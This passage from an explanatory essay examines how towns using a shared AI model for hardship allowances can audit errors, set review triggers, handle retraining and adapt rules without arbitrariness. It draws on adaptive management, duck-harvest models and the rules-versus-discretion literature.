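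Towns will also differ in how they treat people. The mother might get €310 in one town and nothing two streets away in the next. Voters may have chosen this difference, unlike a disagreement between two magistrates, and a council that spends more on care and less on roads is not being irrational. The objection to unequal treatment is stronger when the poorer town wants to pay but can't afford to. The metropolitan reformers wanted bigger authorities partly to make rich suburbs contribute to services in poor districts. A ministry could address much of this concern by setting and funding a minimum allowance that towns may raise.

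It is uncertain how often these failures occur and what prevents them. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin et al., 2024) reviewed the existing studies and found that they largely neglect how polycentric systems change over time, which makes it hard to explain why some work and others do not.

### Twenty towns, one model

Critics also object that many centres duplicate costs, and AI makes this objection stronger because so much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that twenty towns each receive 2,000 hardship requests a year. At the invented prices used earlier, including the cost of errors, the first year would cost:

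| Arrangement | Total for twenty towns (€) |
|---|---|
| Officers decide in every town | 5,400,000 |
| Every town builds its own AI system | 18,000,000 |
| The towns share one AI system | 2,800,000 |

Testing the shared system against each town's own guidance would cost €50,000 a town and raise the system's total cost to €3.8 million, still well below the cost of using officers. Separating provision from production seems to solve the problem, since each council keeps its own definition of hardship and a single supplier runs the model. The police researchers found a similar arrangement efficient for crime laboratories.

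But a model, unlike a laboratory, also interprets the guidance. Suppose that any system has a 10% chance of overlooking care costs. If twenty towns each use a different system, and the systems' faults are independent, two towns on average will make this mistake. A charity can find them by comparing refusals across towns. If all twenty towns share one system, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every town makes the mistake and a 90% chance that none does. If every town makes it, comparing their figures would not reveal the error, and a family that appealed to a body using the same model would probably get the same answer.

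Such towns are polycentric only in form. They have twenty councils and twenty budgets, but one model settles whatever their guidance leaves open. Törnberg raises the same problem with AI agents. Agents that are separate in name may share models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. Buying from two companies is not enough if both products use the same underlying model.

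The towns could keep most of the savings and still have an independent check. Each could have its own officers and a model from another family read a random 100 files a year, and all twenty could pool the disagreements. At €80 for an officer's reading and €20 for a model's, this would cost the twenty towns €200,000 a year. The appeals body should not use the shared model to form its own view. Sharing a model also means that once someone finds an error, the supplier can correct it everywhere at once. A town with 2,000 requests has little power to insist on this alone, so the twenty would do better to negotiate one contract together, with a right to see test results and to learn of any change to the model before it is used on their files.

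## How can rules adapt without becoming arbitrary?

A town that hears about a change to its model in advance still has to decide whether to accept it. It also has to decide when to update its income limit, which goes out of date as rents rise, and its hardship guidance, which can't list every kind of need. If the town never changes anything, its mistakes become permanent, but if it changes things whenever an official sees a reason to, residents can't know what the rule will be next month or whether somebody changed it to help a friend.

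### Policies as hypotheses

People who manage forests and fisheries have long faced this problem, because nature often responds to a policy in ways nobody predicted. *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978) set out an approach now called adaptive management. Managers treat a policy as a hypothesis about what will happen, monitor the results, and revise the policy by a procedure agreed beforehand.

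*Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a book summary from the research institute IIASA, describes a process for choosing and monitoring policies. Scientists, officials and people with opposing interests meet for a few days and build a rough computer model of the problem. Specialists then spend some months collecting the facts the model lacks, and the group meets again to correct the model and compare policies. Monitoring continues after the managers choose a policy.

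The summary also explains why managers find it hard to change course. Canadian forest managers sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, an insect that kills conifers, and saved many jobs. But years of spraying left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by then the alternatives were few and costly. In South Carolina, engineers diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor. This worsened the harbour's silt problem but also generated electricity, so returning the river to its old course became politically impractical. A housing office that dismisses its officers when it buys a model would similarly find it hard to return to human judgement.

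Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, prefer the term adaptive governance, because the people involved also disagree about values and differ in power. They argue that fixed rules are likely to fail because such rules rely too heavily on current knowledge. One of their examples is a 1994 American regulation on the chemicals that disinfectants leave in drinking water. The negotiators could not settle everything, so they agreed on an interim rule and what new data to collect, and agreed to reconsider the rule once they had the data.

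### Thirty years of duck seasons

American duck hunting regulations are an unusually long-running example of binding rules that officials revise on a schedule. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service introduced adaptive management for duck seasons in 1995. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management 2024 Hunting Season* explains that the responsible agencies review the duck population every year, and the service publishes its proposed regulations for public comment.

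The service works with several rival models of the mallard population. They disagree about whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly takes birds that would have died anyway, and about how much crowding reduces breeding. Each model predicts the next count, and the service then adjusts how much it trusts each one:

new weight of a model = old weight × probability the model gave to the actual count / total of these products for all the models

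Suppose two models each start with a weight of 0.5, and one gave the actual count a probability of 0.2 while the other gave it 0.6. Their new weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service uses the weighted models to choose from a short list of season types, from closed to liberal. The procedure can change too. The service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* warns that some of its contents will differ from earlier reports. A new strategy for pintails allowed hunters three a day, the first such limit since 1997 according to Thinking Afield's *2024 Waterfowl Population Survey Results* (2024).

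The results are respectable but hard to attribute to the method. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports 33.4 million breeding ducks in the main survey area, close to the average since 1955, but the fewest mallards in 33 years. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* says the models still show current hunting to be sustainable, and its panel blames drought and lost habitat for falling numbers. Ducks Unlimited is a conservation group with many hunting members, so it has some interest in that conclusion. There is also no comparable population managed differently. If every model omitted the real cause of a decline, shifting weight between them would not reveal it.

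The record shows that an agency can revise a rule every year for three decades while keeping the process predictable. Hunters don't know next year's limit, but they know when the agency will decide, what evidence it will use and how they can object.

### An exception, an amendment and a retrained model

An office can adapt in three ways, which affect the people it serves very differently. An officer can make an exception, the council can amend the rule, or a supplier can retrain the model on newer data.

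| | Exception | Amendment | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An officer pays the mother although she is over the limit | The council adds a deduction for care costs | The supplier refits the model to last year's files |
| Who learns of it | The applicant | Everyone, usually before it takes effect | Often only the supplier and a technician |
| Who has authority | The officer, under the hardship clause | The council, by a vote | Whoever the contract names |
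| How to reverse it | Decide the next case differently, though the family usually keeps the money | Vote again, and reopen past cases if the law allows | Restore the old version, then find and redo the decisions made since |

Retraining a model can in effect change a rule without a vote. Suppose a mother with care costs would have received a payment under the old model in March but is refused under the retrained one in April. The council has not changed its guidance, yet families with care costs are now subject to a different rule. An office can't detect this by checking whether the new model is more accurate overall or results in the same number of people being paid.

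A council office that retrains its model for awarding an allowance could run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past files and read those where the answer changes. If 60 households gain the allowance and 60 lose it, the number of payments stays the same, but if most of those who lose it have high care bills, the retraining has changed the policy and the council should vote on it. If the changes are scattered and mostly correct clear mistakes, an official can approve the new version. In either case, the office should keep the old version, because without it nobody can reverse the change or explain the decisions the old version produced.

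Retraining, unlike exceptions and amendments, can create a feedback loop. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes loops in which a model's output influences people's behaviour, which then becomes data for the next model. If officers usually accept the model's advice and the supplier retrains it on their decisions, the model partly learns from its own earlier answers, so its agreement with officers will rise even if its advice doesn't improve.

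### Why appeals are a poor alarm

Many offices learn about their mistakes mainly from appeals. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions. It wrongly pays 300 households and wrongly refuses 200, an error rate of 5%. The 300 have no reason to complain. Of the 200, some don't know they can appeal, some are ill or can't write a formal letter, and some believe the refusal was correct. If 40 appeal and 30 win, the office learns of only 30 errors, a rate of 0.3%. All 30 are wrongful refusals, although most of the office's errors were wrongful payments.

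The number of appeals can also stay the same while decisions get worse. Suppose wrongful refusals double to 400 the next year, but the office moves its appeal form behind an online login and the share of wrongly refused people who appeal falls from 20% to 10%. The office still receives 40 appeals. A model that writes more convincing refusal letters could also discourage people from appealing, without anyone intending it.

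Appeals bring facts that no auditor would find in the file, and a single appeal can expose a kind of mistake the office had never considered. The office should use appeals to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes, but it needs a random sample to learn how many it makes.

### A trigger at 30 errors

In a random audit, an officer decides a sample of files again without seeing the first decisions. The files must be chosen at random, because officers who choose for themselves may prefer simple or interesting ones. A review trigger is a result, specified in advance, that requires the office to investigate.

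Suppose that the office audits 400 decisions a month and considers a 5% error rate tolerable. Then

expected errors = 400 × 0.05 = 20

standard deviation = √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

The number of errors will therefore usually fall between about 11 and 29 even if nothing has changed. An office that investigated every month with 22 errors would mostly be chasing chance. A trigger at 30 is a little over two standard deviations above the expected number. The table compares it with a trigger at 25:

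| True error rate | Chance of firing in a month, trigger at 30 | Chance of firing in a month, trigger at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 2% | 15% |
| 7.5% | 53% | 85% |
| 10% (doubled) | 96% | over 99% |

If the error rate stays the same, the higher trigger gives a false alarm about once every four years and the lower one nearly twice a year. Both catch a doubling of the error rate almost at once. The lower trigger is mainly useful for smaller rises. If the rate rises to 7.5%, the lower trigger fires after 1.2 months on average and the higher one after 1.9, about three weeks later.

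The lower trigger catches a rise in errors three weeks sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. If each investigation costs €15,000, the extra false alarms cost about €24,000 a year. In an office with 40,000 requests a year, a rise in the error rate to 7.5% means about 83 extra wrong decisions a month, so catching it three weeks sooner prevents about 60. If such a rise happens once a year, the lower trigger is worth the money when preventing a wrong decision is worth more than €400. A family wrongly refused €310 a month loses more than that by the second month. But staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, and that effect is harder to estimate.

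Auditing 400 files a month at the earlier price of €80 each costs €384,000 a year, which is more than the model's €300,000 advantage over the income limit in the example with 40,000 requests. A coded income limit needs some checking too, though. Auditing only 100 files a month would cost a quarter as much, but a trigger at 10 errors would then catch a doubled error rate only about 55% of the time in any one month. A town with 2,000 requests a year receives fewer than 400 a month, so it would have to share an audit with neighbouring towns.

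An overall trigger can also miss a serious failure in a small group. Suppose that 1% of applicants have high care costs and the model starts to get all of them wrong. The expected number of errors rises only from 20 to about 24, and the trigger at 30 fires in roughly one month in eight. Canada's fisheries managers made a related mistake with northern cod. Dietz and colleagues report that in the 1980s the managers treated several distinct populations as one stock and relied on data from offshore fishing. Fishers near the coast were catching ever-smaller fish and doubted the official estimates. The government allowed generous catches, and the fishery collapsed. The housing office could avoid a similar mistake by auditing a separate sample of care-cost files and asking the charities that help carers what they are seeing.

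### Who has to act on the alarm?

In *The State-reinforced self-governance framework*, DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah (2025) name three things the law has to give people before they can adapt: authority (the power to act), responsibility (the duty to act) and the resources to do so. Earlier research on six American river basins, which DeCaro helped to lead, linked failures to adapt with gaps in these three. The evidence comes from case studies, so it can't show how much each one matters, but the categories are useful for identifying what is missing when people fail to adapt.

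Someone who has the authority to change a rule but no duty to review it may do nothing. Australia's welfare department could have stopped averaging incomes when tribunal members rejected the practice, but nothing forced it to reconsider. A complaints officer who must "ensure quality" but can't change the model's instructions gets blamed for problems they can't fix. Even an audit team with both the duty and the authority may fail if its budget covers only 20 files a month.

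The town's regulations could therefore require a named official to open an investigation within a week of the trigger firing, give her a reserved budget for it, and allow her to suspend automatic refusals while it lasts. She should publish the result within two months, even if she finds only a chance fluctuation.

DeCaro and colleagues also list legal devices that make rules more flexible, such as permitted ranges in place of fixed amounts, and sunset clauses, which end a policy on a set date unless somebody renews it. If the town's permission to use the model expires after two years, the council has to look at the audits before it votes again. A deadlocked council could let a good system lapse, so the clause should specify what happens next. Having officers decide without the model works only if the town still employs enough of them.

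Trials in limited areas limit the harm from a mistake while the office learns. The town could use a new model for six months in a few randomly chosen districts, and audit equal numbers of files from those districts and the others. Random choice matters because an office that picks its best-run district will learn little about the rest. Results can also be misleading if applicants or staff behave differently because they know the trial is temporary.

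The town can deal with recurring hardships by turning exceptions into rules. If officers record the fact behind each exception, the town can require the council to consider an amendment once, say, 20 households in a year have cited the same kind of fact. The office also has to count refusals. If officers paid 19 of 20 families with night-care bills, they already follow an unwritten rule, and the council can make it public. If they paid only 10, they disagree with one another, and the council has to decide what the policy is. Common practice is not a sufficient reason to adopt a rule. Officials at the Dutch student grants office, for example, regularly gave girls less than boys, and a public vote would at least have made them defend the practice.

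### The houses on the flood plain

The best-known argument against this flexibility comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government that makes the best possible decision at every moment can end up with a worse result than one that commits to a rule in advance. The paper assumes that the government is competent, well-meaning and clear about its aims.

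One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. Suppose, with invented figures, that owners would gain €3 million by building there instead of elsewhere, that floods would do €15 million of damage, and that a dam would cost the public €10 million. Once the houses exist, the government should build the dam, because it costs less than the damage. If the government can reconsider a decision not to build one, owners who expect it to do so will build the houses, and the country will lose €7 million overall. If they were sure that no dam would ever come, they would stay away, since they would risk €15 million to gain €3 million.

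A housing office could face the same problem with rents. Suppose the town caps its allowance at €600 and tenants fall behind when landlords charge more. Raising the cap helps families who might otherwise lose their homes, so each increase looks right when the council makes it. But if landlords learn that the council always raises the cap when rents rise, they have less reason to hold rents down. This argument applies only where people's choices depend on what they expect the office to do later. It doesn't apply to the mother's night-care bill, because her child's disability doesn't depend on whether the office allows a deduction.

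Kydland and Prescott also simulated something close to adaptive management. A government adjusts a tax credit to steady investment, firms change their behaviour in response, economists re-estimate that behaviour, and the government adjusts the credit again. The policy usually stabilised, but it performed worse than a simple fixed formula. In one case, results improved for two rounds, then became worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings grew with every round. Because the simulations use assumed settings, they show that repeated revision can do harm, but not how often it does. An office could do similar harm by retraining a model every month on the behaviour of people who are learning to respond to it.

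Frequent change also harms people who obey the law and want to plan. If the mother signs a twelve-month lease because the office has promised her €310 a month, a better rule introduced in June may leave her with rent she can't pay. She needs to know what the rule is now and how long she can rely on it.

### Fixing the procedure for change

A rule can give different results in different circumstances without anyone exercising discretion. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule may set out in advance how policymakers should respond to different circumstances. An income limit that rises every January with a published rent index is still a rule, and nobody at the office decides whether this year's tenants deserve an increase. If the town is worried that a landlord could influence the index, it can use one for the whole region, which no single landlord can move.

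Some changes can't be put into a formula, but the procedure for making them can still be public and fixed. Kydland and Prescott want rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could set rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. The delay makes it hard for a government to use a new rule to rescue people from choices they have just made.

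Two years would be far too long to wait to fix a programming error that underpays everybody. The town should therefore separate corrections from amendments. If the program departs from the published rule, the office should fix it at once and repay what it owes. If the council wants to change the rule itself, it should announce the change, wait for a set period and let existing awards run their full term. This would protect the mother's lease. An emergency procedure can allow faster changes if the regulations define an emergency and end the change automatically after a few months.

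A procedure is a limited safeguard against arbitrary change, because a council that can write one can usually repeal it. A procedure set by national law is harder for the council to avoid, though a parliament can change that too. Still, an official who breaks a published procedure has to do so publicly, and someone who loses money as a result can point to a specific breach in court.

### What AI regulators might copy

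Several writers now want to regulate AI itself in this way. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI behaves like other complex systems, in which many parts interact and a small fault can spread widely. They want regulators to act early and on a large scale, revise their methods as evidence arrives, and set thresholds for intervention that allow for chain reactions. They compare AI with a pandemic, where a lockdown does most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Their argument is a fair challenge to a monthly trigger. If twenty towns share a model, a faulty update can reach every applicant in a day, so the office would do better to test the update beforehand than to wait for 30 errors.

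Kolt and colleagues also examined how existing frameworks provide for change. The American standards agency NIST calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. The EU's AI Act lets officials amend certain provisions, including its list of high-risk uses. But neither framework specifies what evidence would lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily consider this a defect, because a detailed list of triggers could miss developments nobody foresaw. The housing office's trigger suggests a compromise in which officials must hold a review when a fixed number is reached, but remain free to decide its outcome and to open reviews for unlisted reasons.

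In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that sorting AI systems into risk categories often fails because companies redesign products to fit a lower category and the harm moves elsewhere. He proposes that regulators map who responds to whom, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as people adjust. The warning about companies is plausible, but a simulation depends on assumptions about how companies will respond, and the regulator doesn't know how they will.

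Both works are proposals based on theory and on comparisons with fields such as climate policy and public health. Neither has evidence like the duck counts, which have been used to test predictions against results in most years since 1995. The twenty towns could produce some evidence if ten of them, chosen at random, adopted the audit and the trigger while the others kept relying on appeals. After two years, an outside team could read the same number of files from each group and compare the errors.
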